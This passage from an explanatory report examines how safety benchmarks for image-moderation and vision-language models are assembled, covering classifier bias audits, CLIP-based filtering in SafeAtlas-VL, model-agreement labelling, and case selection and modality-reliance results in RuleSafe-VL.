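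Conceptual Captions consists mostly of ordinary pictures. Violating images probably disappear faster because hosts have a reason to remove them. In an extreme case, LAION estimated that 1,228 (55%) of the 2,236 links it matched were already dead. Child protection organisations actively pursue the images behind those links, so the rate for hateful memes or gore is likely to be much lower.

When a benchmark loses violating and permitted images at different rates, a system's score changes even if the system stays the same. Suppose a benchmark has 500 violating and 500 permitted images, and a system catches 80% of the violations while wrongly flagging 10% of the permitted images. Its F1 is 0.84. Then half of the violating images and a fifth of the permitted ones disappear. If the lost images were as hard to classify as the rest, the system's F1 is now 0.82. If hosts removed the most blatant images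 first, recall would fall as well. A newer system tested on the smaller set would then look worse than an equally accurate older one tested on the full set, so a fair comparison has to use only the images that both systems were tested on.

### When harmless images are missing

Benchmark builders search for candidate images by harm category, so the permitted images in a benchmark are often ones they found while looking for violations. These near misses are a demanding test of over-flagging, but they are a poor sample of what most people post. A search for violence or pornography would rarely turn up a family at dinner or a woman playing tennis.

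Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers on such everyday pictures. "NSFW" stands for "not safe for work", and the classifiers mainly look for sexual content. Researchers had already used all three to filter datasets or generated images, or offered them for that purpose:

- NSFW-CNN is a conventional image classifier that the makers of the RedCaps dataset used as a filter.
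- CLIP-classifier is a small network that takes CLIP's image vector as its input. LAION trained it and released it along with LAION-5B.
- CLIP-distance, the safety checker in the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, flags an image if its CLIP vector is close enough to that of any of 17 undisclosed concepts.

The test pictures came from Conceptual Captions and from MSCOCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. Annotators in earlier projects had recorded the perceived gender of the people in them, and Leu and colleagues used only pictures in which everyone was recorded as the same gender, which gave them 7,648 pictures of women and 15,086 of men. They added 11,685 pictures without people as a control. They treated all these pictures as safe, so any flag counted as a false positive.

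| Classifier | Conceptual Captions: women | Conceptual Captions: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men | Pictures without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 10 of 11,685 |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 1 of 11,685 |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 131 of 11,685 |

LAION's classifier flagged nearly one in five pictures of women from Conceptual Captions, compared with one in 150 pictures of men. Conceptual Captions is a loosely filtered web collection, so it may contain more revealing photographs of women than of men, which could explain some of the gap. MSCOCO is probably a fairer comparison, and the classifier still flagged pictures of women there more than six times as often as pictures of men. Leu and colleagues found that most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing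 for a camera. CLIP-distance treated pictures of women and men in MSCOCO almost identically.

Leu and colleagues produced heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced each classifier's decision. For LAION's classifier, they covered random parts of a picture and measured how the score changed. The heatmaps centred on faces, particularly women's. In one picture, the classifier reacted to a woman's face although a man with far more bare skin was standing next to her. CLIP-distance made a different kind of error, flagging pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

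CLIP-distance flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children under 15, its highest rate for any age group, and many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. LAION's classifier flagged 1.2% of the children but 12.3% of people aged 15 to 29. All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. That result is less certain because lighter-skinned people appeared in about eight times as many pictures, and the comparison did not separate skin tone from gender or age.

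In their audit, Leu and colleagues measured over-flagging but not missed harm, because they lacked a well-labelled set of NSFW images and had ethical concerns about downloading one. Their over-flagging rates are for three particular classifiers, and a current VLM might behave quite differently.

The choice of permitted images could have hidden the problem almost completely. LAION's classifier produced one false positive in 11,685 pictures without people, and a benchmark whose permitted images were all landscapes, objects and animals would have shown only that error rate. Removing recognisable people, as Wang and colleagues did when they excluded identifiable faces from SafeAtlas-VL, protects privacy but makes errors triggered by faces much harder to find.

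A filter can also remove the images that would reveal its mistakes. The classifier behind the stricter version of Re-LAION-5B appears to be the one that Leu and colleagues audited. They counted pictures scoring above 0.7 as flagged, while LAION removed everything above 0.45, a threshold that removes at least as many harmless pictures. If the audit's results carry over, the cleaned collection has too few everyday photographs of women, and a benchmark drawn from it would make the classifier look fairer than it is.

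Adding a few ordinary photographs of people to a benchmark won't always be enough to reveal that a classifier flags women more often than men. With 200 pictures of women and 200 of men from MSCOCO, LAION's classifier would flag about ten pictures of women and one or two of men, a visible difference. NSFW-CNN's rate for women is more than three times its rate for men, but it would flag only about two pictures of women and perhaps one of a man, which could easily be chance. To detect a gap that small, a benchmark needs thousands of harmless pictures in each group.

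## How do automatic filters cut millions of images to a usable set?

No team can look through hundreds of millions of images, so software has to discard nearly all of them. For SafeAtlas-VL, published in August 2026, Wang and colleagues reduced 238.2 million candidates to a training set of 746,895 different images, about 0.3% of the pool.

That 0.3% understates the share of images that passed the filters, because Wang and colleagues then sampled from the filtered and labelled images to balance the set by harm category and level of risk. They give no counts for the steps in between, so readers can't calculate how many images each filter removed.

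### What was in the pool

| Route | Images (millions) | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Direct collection from news, social media, streaming and literary sites | 146.08 | 61.3% |
| Search engines | 38.05 | 16.0% |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 27.27 | 11.4% |
| All web images | 211.40 | 88.7% |
| Image generators | 26.80 | 11.3% |
| Total | 238.20 | 100% |

The largest row, direct collection, includes both stills from streaming series and photographs from social networks, so these figures don't show how much of the violence in the pool is acted.

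The generated images came from about 1.1 million prompts. Some were from existing collections of risky prompts, including T2ISafety. Another 500,000 were ordinary prompts from DiffusionDB that a language model rewrote to make them risky while keeping their subject and style. Each prompt went to several of seven generators, about six on average. Each generator made four images per prompt, so the average prompt produced about 24 images.

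### Children, faces and watermarks

Wang and colleagues first excluded images flagged as showing minors, identifiable faces or visible watermarks, along with images that raised clear concerns about privacy or ownership. These exclusions are reasonable for a public dataset, but they also remove almost all images of several kinds of harm. Most pictures that humiliate a particular person show that person's face, and footage of real violence often carries the watermark of a news agency or video app.

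The exclusions conflict with the dataset's own list of harms. Wang and colleagues later search for scenes of bullying in schools, which is hard to show without children, and for fake IDs and passports, which normally have a face on them. The remaining images of these scenes will mostly be pictures of people from behind, drawings, blurred documents and whatever the flagging software missed.

The paper mentions this step when describing the web images and doesn't say whether it also applied to the generated ones. If it didn't, nearly every clear face in the set is generated, and a system's errors on faces would be errors on generated images.

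### Size, brightness and blur

The next filter removed exact duplicates and images that were too large, too small, too bright, too dark or blurred. Wang and colleagues don't give the limits they used.

A quality filter removes thumbnails, blank pictures and broken files. It can also remove an assault filmed at night on a phone, a still from a security camera, or a picture forwarded so often that little detail is left. A brightness limit can remove a screenshot of a threatening text message because most of it is white background. The poor quality of these images comes from how people record and share harmful material.

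This filter probably keeps a larger share of generated images than of amateur photographs, because generators produce standard sizes and usually sharp, evenly lit pictures. That would change the mix of sources as described earlier. Measuring the effect would require counting the images from each source before and after filtering.

### Near-duplicates

Wang and colleagues also merged cropped, resized and recompressed copies, using their threshold of 0.95 CLIP similarity. Comparing every pair in a pool of 238 million would take about 28 quadrillion comparisons, so they used FAISS, a software library that quickly finds each vector's nearest neighbours. They then joined the matching pairs into groups and kept the best-quality image in each.

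Two images with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 are not always copies. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2, a model trained on images without any text. From these, it built a test of 150 pairs with questions about visible differences, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. CLIP tends to overlook several kinds of difference, including the number of objects, their positions, the presence of a particular feature, and written text.

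Small differences between images can decide whether one breaks a policy. A filter that merges images above 0.95 similarity could drop the only video frame that shows a hand holding a knife, or treat a hateful meme as a copy of a harmless one that uses the same photograph. If the filter keeps the sharper copy and that is the harmless meme, the hateful one is lost. The filter could also remove one image from a pair of nearly identical safe and unsafe images, which are useful because they differ so little.

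*Eyes Wide Shut?* searched specifically for such mistakes, so its pairs show that they can happen but not that they are common. A slightly higher threshold wouldn't prevent them all, because *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) found pairs that scored between 0.96 and 0.99 despite obvious differences. A better encoder may help more. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP models to capture more visual detail, and they matched more of these difficult pairs to the right captions than the original models did.

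Grouping near-duplicates can merge images whose similarity is below the threshold. If image A is a near-duplicate of B, and B of C, all three end up in one group, however different A and C are. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between two vectors, so two such steps in the same direction make 36 degrees, a similarity of about 0.81. In a long chain of video frames, the first and last could show quite different things, yet the filter would keep only one image from the chain.

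### Matching images to descriptions of harm

Most of the remaining images have nothing to do with safety. To find the relevant ones, Wang and colleagues divided 15 harm categories into 55 narrower classes and had two language models write keywords and scene descriptions for each class. The models produced more than 8,480 short texts, and people then removed the ambiguous or irrelevant ones.

The filter compares each image with every text. The relevance of image I to class u is its similarity to the best-matching text in that class:

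rel(I, u) = the highest sim(I, t) among all texts t in class u

Here sim is CLIP similarity. The filter finds the class with the highest relevance and keeps the image only if that value exceeds 0.3.

This example uses an invented photograph of two men forcing open the door of a parked car. The scores are also invented, but the texts below are from SafeAtlas-VL.

| Text | Class | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
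| "A photo containing someone stealing property" | Theft | 0.31 |
| "An image of shoplifting in stores" | Theft | 0.22 |
| "A photo containing scenes of a traffic stop" | Traffic and Driving Offenses | 0.28 |
| "An image showing physical aggression" | Violent | 0.24 |

If these were the only texts, the image's relevance would be 0.31 to theft, 0.28 to traffic offences and 0.24 to violence. The highest score is above 0.3, so the filter keeps the image and records it under theft. If a photo of the same break-in taken from across the street had a top score of 0.29, the filter would discard it. A picture of a man locked out of his own car might score 0.31 and pass, even though it shows no theft.

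#### Harms without a description

An image can pass only if it resembles something on the list, and the list has gaps. None of the 55 classes is named for self-harm or sexual content, although both are categories in UnsafeBench. The text "An image of explicit nudity" is in the class for sexism. The four sample keywords for the class on lending all mention PayPal, so they don't help much in finding advertisements from other lenders.

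The filter will also tend to miss a new hate symbol, or a photograph of someone's front door posted so that strangers can harass them. A few such images will get through because they happen to match one of the thousands of texts, but a benchmark maker can't rely on chance matches to cover a category.

Generated images have an advantage over web photographs here too. Wang and colleagues used the scene descriptions for some of their generation prompts, so the filter compares some generated images with the text they were made from.

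#### What a cut-off of 0.3 means

The same cut-off can be lenient with one version of CLIP and strict with another. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines a filter that keeps the 30% of web images that best match their captions. The cut-off that keeps this share is 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. Wang and colleagues don't say which version they used.

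Hong and colleagues applied the larger version to 12.8 million image-caption pairs. The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions, against 30% of all pairs. It kept images from stock photo sites and from American and British news sites at much higher rates than average. Before filtering, there were about 11,000 pictures with a single face, and software had classified 42% more of them as male than as female. Among the pictures the filter kept, the gap was 64%.

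These results only partly apply to SafeAtlas-VL. Its filter ignores an image's original caption, so the caption's language can't directly affect the outcome. Stock photo sites may also have done well because they write accurate captions, which wouldn't help them with SafeAtlas-VL's filter. The gap between men and women could come from the pictures, the captions or both. Hong and colleagues could not separate these causes, and their gender figures depend on a commercial face-analysis service that makes mistakes.

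CLIP's associations between people and crime are a more direct worry for a filter that searches for crimes. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) objects to using CLIP as a filter partly for this reason, citing a test by CLIP's makers in which the model assigned about 14% of pictures of Black people to labels from a list that included "animal", "thief" and "criminal". If similar associations affect the theft descriptions, the filter will select too many innocent pictures of Black people as candidates for theft. Removing identifiable faces would reduce the problem but might not eliminate it.

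#### How many matches are really harmful

The finished training set has safety labels for 228,727 images, separate from its labels for the requests and responses that VLMs wrote about the images. Of these images, 155,474, or 68%, are in the safest of five levels, although every one of them had matched a text about harm. This share is consistent with a filter that measures resemblance, but it isn't the filter's error rate, because sampling affected it.

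A filter trained to recognise harm has a similar problem when harm is rare. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, ran classifiers for pornography and disturbing content over 99.2 million Flickr photographs, and most of the high-scoring images they kept were harmless.

When harmful images are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can select mostly harmless ones. Suppose that one image in 1,000 in a pool of 100 million is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of the harmful images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It selects 90,000 harmful images and 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its selection is harmful.

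Sarridis and colleagues used the false alarms as training examples, because a classifier learns more from harmless images it wrongly flags than from obviously harmless ones. False alarms are also useful as permitted images in a benchmark, although a set selected with one classifier will contain mainly that classifier's errors.

### Labelling by agreement

GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each assigned every image one of the five risk levels and a harm category, and an image stayed in the set only if the two models agreed. A third model, Qwen3.5, only repaired badly formatted answers and invalid categories.

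Requiring two models to agree can remove clearly harmful images if they must also agree on the category, as the description suggests. The text "An image of illegal drug production" appears in two of the 55 classes, one under illegal activities and the other under false public information. If one model put a picture of a drug laboratory in the first category and the other put it in the second, the filter would discard the picture even though both labeled it unsafe.

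Filtering probably also removes pictures that need judgement, such as a staged stabbing, a surgical wound or a news photograph of a lynching. Some of these survive because the models can agree that an image is borderline. Two of the five levels are for images that lean one way or the other, and a third is for uncertain cases. Dropping disputed images also tends to change the scores of the systems tested afterwards, as a later section discusses.

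Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label. Both models come from OpenAI and may share training data and policies, so they could make the same mistake. For requests and responses, Wang and colleagues instead used three models from different developers, and they used the pattern of disagreement to set the risk level rather than discarding disputed items.

### What people checked

Human reviewers checked 100 images from each of the 15 categories, along with one request and one response per image. They judged 94.3% of these 4,500 items correct, which leaves about 257 mistakes. The 1,500 images could account for all of these mistakes or none, so the error rate for images alone could be anywhere from 0% to 17%.

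The reviewers mainly checked whether the items belonged together and fitted their category. Wang and colleagues then used the results to improve the descriptions and prompts before the final run, so the finished set may score higher than 94.3%. Results were much weaker in a stricter test of the risk levels, in which five people assigned levels to 600 items, a third of them images. Their most common answer for each item matched the dataset's level exactly in 52.5% of cases and was at most one level away in 83.8%.

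Both checks covered only items that the filters had kept, so they can't show how many harmful images the filters discarded. That number could be large. The finished set includes 73,253 images labelled above the safest level and omits about 237 million images from the pool. If one in 1,000 of the omitted images broke the policy (an invented rate), the set would be missing about 237,000 violations, more than three times as many as it contains. Many would be duplicates, and sampling rather than filtering would have removed some, but only an audit of rejected images could show what kinds of harm they include.

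Outsiders can't do that audit because the published data doesn't let them count how many images from each source survived. Wang and colleagues have so far released 594,487 of the training images. The release omits the description that each image matched and the generator, if any, that made it, though their internal records include both. It also omits how each image entered the pool.

### How much the choice of filtering model matters

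Different filtering models can select very different sets of images from the same pool. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested three models for sorting 82,880 generated images into safe and unsafe, using a random sample of 400. Two people labelled the sample independently, with good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.786), and settled their differences by discussion.

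| Safety checker | Agreement with the human labels | Images classified differently from the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 59.0% | 164 |
| Classifier from the earlier study *Unsafe Diffusion* | 73.5% | 106 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 89.2% | 43 |

When there are only two possible answers, two checkers that are both wrong about an image give it the same answer. The first and last checkers must therefore disagree on at least 164 − 43 = 121 images, so switching from one to the other would change the outcome for at least 30% of the sample.

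Part of the difference comes from what each checker was designed to detect. Stable Diffusion's checker, which Leu and colleagues audited under the name CLIP-distance, mainly checks for sexual content. Leng and colleagues also counted violence, hate, disturbing scenes and political content as unsafe, so it was bound to do badly by their definition. The agreement rates don't distinguish between harmful images a checker missed and harmless ones it flagged, and the ranking could be different on web photographs.

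Newer models differ just as much. On the 1,000 image cases in the SafeAtlas benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 70% for LLaVAShield and 26% for Llama Guard 4, both built to moderate conversations that include images. Because the labels came from GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, these scores partly measure how closely each model agrees with OpenAI's models about what is harmful.

Even the Moderation API, the best of the three checkers, fails to screen out meaningless generated images. Leng and colleagues gave generators 50 crude, oddly phrased prompts from the forum 4chan, and some of the results were black patches, unrecognisable shapes or pictures of the prompt's own words. These made up 80% of the images from SD3.5 Large, a recent version of Stable Diffusion, but at most 4.5% of those from five generators built on language models. The Moderation API labelled 99.4% of the meaningless images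 safe. That label is accurate for a black patch, but a benchmark that accepted these labels would fill up with permitted images that no system could get wrong. A blur or brightness filter won't reliably remove the meaningless images either, because many of them are sharp and normally lit.

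## How are the final cases chosen from the pool?

An automatic filter can't determine whether a policy gives one clear answer for a particular image and text, so someone has to check that before a candidate becomes a case. Lu, Wang and colleagues described this final selection in unusual detail for their May 2026 benchmark, RuleSafe-VL, and also published the make-up of its pool.

### The pool and the final set

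RuleSafe-VL covers three policy families: nudity and sexualised content, dangerous or harmful behaviour, and graphic content such as injuries. It takes candidates for all three from Open Images, a collection of about nine million Flickr photographs. For the dangerous and graphic families, it adds a set of violent scenes from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle and images from BeaverTails-V, which Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) built in *Safe RLHF-V* to make VLMs' answers safer. More images of dangerous behaviour come from a weapon-detection dataset. The remaining nudity candidates are artworks from WikiArt and stock photographs from Pexels.

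| Source | Nudity | Dangerous behaviour | Graphic content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaponDetection | – | 7,404 | – | 7,404 |
| Open Images V7 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 6,500 |
| Kaggle Violence Detection | – | 4,282 | 1,642 | 5,924 |
| BeaverTails-V | – | 4,893 | 800 | 5,693 |
| WikiArt | 1,967 | – | – | 1,967 |
| Pexels | 466 | – | – | 466 |
| All candidates (approximate) | 5,433 | 18,579 | 3,942 | 27,954 |
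| Final cases | 666 | 838 | 662 | 2,166 |
| Cases per 100 candidates | 12.3 | 4.5 | 16.8 | 7.7 |

The list of sources also includes two datasets without counts, one for screenshots of malicious code and one for animal abuse. The counts for the other six sources already add up to the total, so these two either contributed nothing or are included in another row.

The last row of the table gives the share of images kept only if every case uses a different image. The same photograph of a rifle could appear in one case with an offer to sell it and in another with a museum caption. If the makers reused images in this way, they kept fewer images than there are cases. The true retention rates could therefore be lower than these figures, but not higher.

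Dangerous behaviour makes up 66% of the pool but only 39% of the final cases. The three families ended up with similar numbers of cases, so dangerous behaviour, which had by far the most candidates, had to lose the most. Its smaller share doesn't necessarily mean its images were worse.

### From rules to candidate cases

Lu, Wang and colleagues first filtered the 186 policy statements they had collected, dropping those that nobody could check against a post, such as rules about account history or legal procedure. They merged overlapping statements, which left 24, and split these into the 93 atomic rules. A content rule concerns what the post shows, a context rule its setting or audience, and a justification rule its purpose, such as warning people about a danger.

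They also recorded 92 relations between rules:

- An override (31 relations) lets one rule cancel the effect of another, as when a policy permits violent footage that the person posting condemns.
- A threshold shift (24) makes another rule stricter or more lenient.
- A gating relation (13) means that one rule applies only if another is satisfied first.
- Independent rules (24) don't affect each other.

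Two trained annotators classified the rules and relations separately, and a third person settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for rules and 0.76 for relations.

In 30 of the 31 overrides, a justification rule cancels a content rule, so a case that tests such an override has to show something the policy normally prohibits but that someone could have a good reason to post. This rules out pictures of harmless objects and pictures so extreme that no purpose could excuse them.

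The makers then matched images from the pool to the policy statements. For situations that a policy leaves open, they had a language model draft descriptions of possible cases and used these to search for images. This resembles the description matching in SafeAtlas-VL and probably has the same weakness, since it finds images that look like the model's descriptions of borderline cases.

### Votes that send cases to experts

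Two VLMs each judged every candidate case twice, giving four provisional judgements per case. If all four agreed, the benchmark's makers kept the case and made it eligible for an audit. If the judgements split 3–1 or 2–2, an expert reviewed the case. The audit covered 300 of the unanimous cases to find errors that the two models shared.

SafeAtlas-VL also used two models to label images, but it removed any image on which they disagreed. RuleSafe-VL examined disputed cases more closely and kept most of them.

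Four votes from two models provide less evidence than four independent votes. On a yes-or-no question, a 3–1 split can only happen if one of the models gives two different answers. A 2–2 split means either that each model repeats its own answer and the two answers differ, or that both models change their answers. Asking each model twice therefore catches cases that a model answers inconsistently, and asking a second model catches some of the mistakes that the first one makes consistently. If both consistently make the same mistake, the vote is 4–0 and the case looks safe.

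In a fixed order, reviewers wrote down what the image and text showed, marked which rules this evidence triggered, and judged whether those rules led to a single outcome. The worksheet did not start with the question of whether the post broke the policy, presumably to keep reviewers from deciding first and looking for reasons afterwards. The adjudicating expert could see the models' votes but was not supposed to follow the majority.

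The paper reports 1,161 adjudicated cases. Experts confirmed the majority judgement in 651, revised something in 440 and removed 86. These outcomes add up to 1,177, 16 more than the stated total, and the counts for each policy family are also off by five or six. Perhaps some cases from the audit were included in one count but not the other. With either total, experts revised something in more than a third of the cases, which is a strong reason not to use the models' votes as labels when they split.

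The unanimous cases are harder to assess. Lu, Wang and colleagues describe all 2,166 cases as expert-reviewed, but the adjudicated and audited cases together total fewer than 1,500. More than 700 of the final cases therefore seem to rest on the two models' agreement, without an expert checking each one. If 5% of the unanimous labels were wrong, an audit of 300 would find about 15 errors. That would be enough to reveal a problem, but the audit would correct only the errors in its sample.

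### Grounds for removal

The reviewers could remove a case for any of five reasons:

- **Insufficient evidence:** the image and text don't support the rule that the case was meant to trigger.
- **Unresolved policy ambiguity:** the policy statement allows several incompatible readings.
- **Image-text mismatch:** the image and text point to conflicting or unstable interpretations.
- **Private signals:** a decision would require the user's history, the status of the account, or other data that only the platform has.
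- **Unsupported context:** a decision would depend on intent, audience, identity or purpose, and neither the case nor the context that the testers supply gives this information.

The 86 removals are spread evenly over the families (27, 29 and 30) and make up about 4% of the cases that reached this stage. They can't have changed an overall score much, but they could matter more for particular failure modes. Sarcastic posts often pair friendly text with an unfriendly picture, and if reviewers can't settle on one reading of such a post, the mismatch rule removes it. Subtler examples may be lost this way, though a clear one like the skunk should remain.

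The benchmark lost far more before any cases were written, when its makers dropped the policy statements about accounts and private data. This left out whole kinds of harm, such as a campaign of messages that are each harmless alone. These harms aren't among the 86 removals because nobody wrote cases for them.

### Why most cases have no verdict

Of the 2,166 cases, 1,248 (57.6%) are "underdetermined", meaning the image and text aren't enough to tell whether the post breaks the policy. For example, a photograph of a deep cut with a neutral caption might be allowed in a first-aid course and prohibited on a service for children. The share of underdetermined cases is similar in all three families, from 54.1% for nudity to 59.8% for dangerous behaviour.

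Lu, Wang and colleagues deliberately included underdetermined cases to test whether a system notices that it lacks information. This would be hard to measure with few such cases. If only 5% of cases were underdetermined, there would be about 108, or 36 per family, and a few lucky guesses would noticeably change a system's score.

RuleSafe-VL uses the same cases in a second test, which adds an audience (general or child-oriented) and a purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety) and requires the system to give a verdict. An audience and a purpose from these short lists are enough to settle the underdetermined cases that stayed, unlike those that reviewers removed for unsupported context. The benchmark can therefore show whether a system takes into account who will see a nude picture, but it can hardly show whether the system takes into account the pictured person's consent.

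The table gives the best model's score on each of RuleSafe-VL's four tasks, along with the average score of two experts. Scores are Macro-F1 except in the last row. The experts labelled a sample of 450 cases and hadn't taken part in the final adjudication of those cases.

| Task | Best model | Its score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the rules that a case triggers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
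| Identify how rules affect each other | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge whether a case is decidable | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Give a verdict once the context is known | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Give the right verdict in every context supplied for a case | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4% | 84.2% |

The experts' scores suggest that trained people can reproduce most labels, at least on the cases that weren't removed. The task on relations between rules uses only the policy text, so the choice of images can't affect it.

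The added contexts also show over-flagging that a plain verdict would miss. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, prohibited the post in almost every context, so it was right in 100% of the contexts where the policy prohibits the post and 2.3% of those where the policy permits it. Claude Opus 4.6 was more balanced, at 71.4% and 63.1% respectively.

Some types of context are too rare to support a conclusion. Only 37 of the 2,194 contexts are medical, and only five of those belong to the nudity family. If a system wrongly flagged photographs of breast examinations, its overall benchmark score would barely drop. The paper reports that GPT-5.4 is 43.1% accurate on medical contexts, averaged over the three families. If the test used all the contexts, one answer about medical nudity would change that average by nearly seven points.

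An ordinary score for decisions to leave posts up or take them down can use only the 918 cases that have a verdict without added context.

### What the sources favour and leave out

Weapon-detection images make up 40% of the dangerous-behaviour candidates. A dataset with the same name is available on the sharing site Hugging Face. Its card, *Weapon and Threat Detection Dataset* by Subh775, lists 29 kinds of object, including "Pistol", "Rifle", "Knife" and "Victim". This dataset has 9,657 images, while the pool has 7,404, so it may be a different version or a different dataset. People use collections like these to train software that draws a box around each weapon, so the weapon has to be visible and recognisable.

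Cases built from these images should be good for testing whether a model overlooks a gun in plain sight or treats every gun as a violation, even at a shooting range. They are of little use for testing dangerous behaviour without a weapon, such as playing a choking game or mixing household chemicals. The list of 29 classes has several names for the same guns but none for explosives, drugs or poisons. Other sources may fill some of these gaps, though another 23% of the family comes from the violence collection.

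BeaverTails-V supplies 26% of the dangerous family and covers more subjects. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 write keywords for 20 harm categories, refined them by hand, searched the Russian search engine Yandex, and filtered the results manually over several rounds. The images probably lean towards typical examples, as keyword search results tend to. Ji and colleagues also criticised earlier datasets for containing too many safe images and aimed for fewer. This suits their purpose but leaves a benchmark maker with fewer harmless lookalikes to choose from.

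The nudity pool consists of 55% Open Images photographs, 36% artworks and 9% stock pictures. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Open Images Dataset V4* how they assembled an earlier version of Open Images. In November 2015 they identified all Flickr photographs with a licence that permits reuse. They then used Flickr's and Google's safety filters to remove pornography, medical pictures, violence and memes, and dropped any image that also appeared elsewhere on the web. The largest source of nudity candidates is therefore a collection from which its makers tried to remove sexual images.

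They didn't fully succeed. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) examined 1.74 million training images from another version of the collection and identified 43,395 (2.5%) as potentially inappropriate, many of them pornographic. The nudity left to find was therefore what the filters had missed. Such images may be harder than average for software to recognise, or they may be milder, and in either case blatant pornography should be scarcer. The same doubt applies to graphic content, since 38% of the candidates come from this collection and its makers had filtered out violence and medical pictures.

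Flickr's users uploaded those photographs themselves, but none of the three nudity sources provides posts in which people share revealing pictures of themselves along with their own words. Such posts can be hard to moderate on a social network. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined posts that Bluesky's automated moderation had missed. That system compares scores from Hive, a commercial classifier, with fixed thresholds. Some posts had near-perfect scores for categories such as "general suggestive" but went unlabelled because Bluesky had no rule for those categories. RuleSafe-VL would probably not reveal that a system is weak on suggestive selfies or advertisements for paid sexual content.

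The artworks raise a different problem. If most of the permitted nudes are paintings and most of the prohibited ones are photographs, a system could score well by distinguishing paintings from photographs. That distinction is partly relevant, since a policy may well allow nudity in art. But such a system would also allow pornographic drawings and pornographic generated images in a painted style, and an art collection will contain few of either. Testing for this would also require pornographic drawings and artistic nude photographs.

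These are inferences from the pool, because the paper breaks down its final cases and scores by policy family, rule type, decidability and context, but not by image source. If weapon-detection images survived at the same rate as the rest of their family, they would account for about 334 of the family's 838 cases, but the published counts would also fit any number from 0 to 838. Readers can't tell from the paper how many images each source lost, or whether a model does worse on paintings than on photographs. The makers plan to release an image reference for each case, and source identifiers where they can't distribute the image, so other researchers may be able to sort the cases by source.

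### Better scores without the image

Lu, Wang and colleagues also tested how much the models rely on each input. They asked the models to judge whether a case was decidable from the image and text together, from the text alone, and from the image alone. The table shows Macro-F1 scores. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Model | Text alone | Text with image | Change when the image is added | Image alone |
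|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.4 | 47.0 | −18.4 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 51.7 | −16.3 | 39.3 |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 60.4 | 48.7 | −11.7 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.1 | 58.6 | −7.5 | 35.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.0 | 60.1 | −2.9 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.1 | 59.2 | −0.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3 | 34.6 | +1.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.1 | 64.5 | +3.4 | 31.2 |

Six of the eight models scored higher without the image, though Qwen3-VL-8B did so by less than one point. GPT-5.4 was barely better than chance with the image and scored 16 points higher without it.

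Lu, Wang and colleagues conclude that some models exploit cues in the text about how the policy is framed or what information is missing, without fully taking the image into account. Making the instructions clearer by listing the relevant rules in the prompt didn't reliably help. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points.

The cases themselves may be part of the explanation. According to the makers' records of which inputs were enough for a decision, the text alone gives the same answer as the whole case 83% of the time, and the image alone does so about 73% of the time. The image therefore changes the answer given by the text in only about one case in six, and a system that judged the text perfectly but ignored the image would beat every model in the table and come close to the experts.

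The wording of the texts could also reveal which cases are underdetermined. A photograph from a weapon-detection dataset has no post attached, so its text had to be added later. A language model drafted descriptions for situations that the policy leaves open. If its phrasing carried over into the texts of the underdetermined cases, those texts may sound vaguer than the others, and a system could pick them out without understanding the policy. There is no direct evidence of this, but it would be the same kind of shortcut as telling cases apart by whether the picture is sharp or blurry.

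Model error is also part of the explanation. Given both the image and the text, GPT-5.4 recognised 78% to 83% of the decidable cases in each family but only 14% to 34% of the underdetermined ones, which it usually treated as decidable. A picture of a rifle or an open wound may push a model towards a verdict that it would not reach from the text alone. If so, the low scores reflect the overconfidence that the benchmark was built to find.

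The makers recorded separate answers for whether the text alone is sufficient and whether the whole case is. If they scored the text-only condition against the text-only answers, the 16-point gap isn't just the drop caused by adding an image.

Ji and colleagues ran a similar comparison on BeaverTails-V, with a different outcome. They measured how often a VLM gave unsafe answers to harmful requests with and without the image. For Qwen2-VL-7B, adding the image raised this share from 3.6% to 27.6%, compared with a rise from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL, an earlier dataset. They take the larger rise as a sign that the images in their dataset contribute more to the harm. That may be true of the images together with the requests written for them, but RuleSafe-VL built new cases around the images. An image that mattered in its original dataset can become almost irrelevant when the new text is enough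 to answer the question. When a model judges decidability, replacing the weapon photographs might therefore change its score less than rewriting the texts.

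## What happens to a score when cases are kept for agreement or for difficulty?

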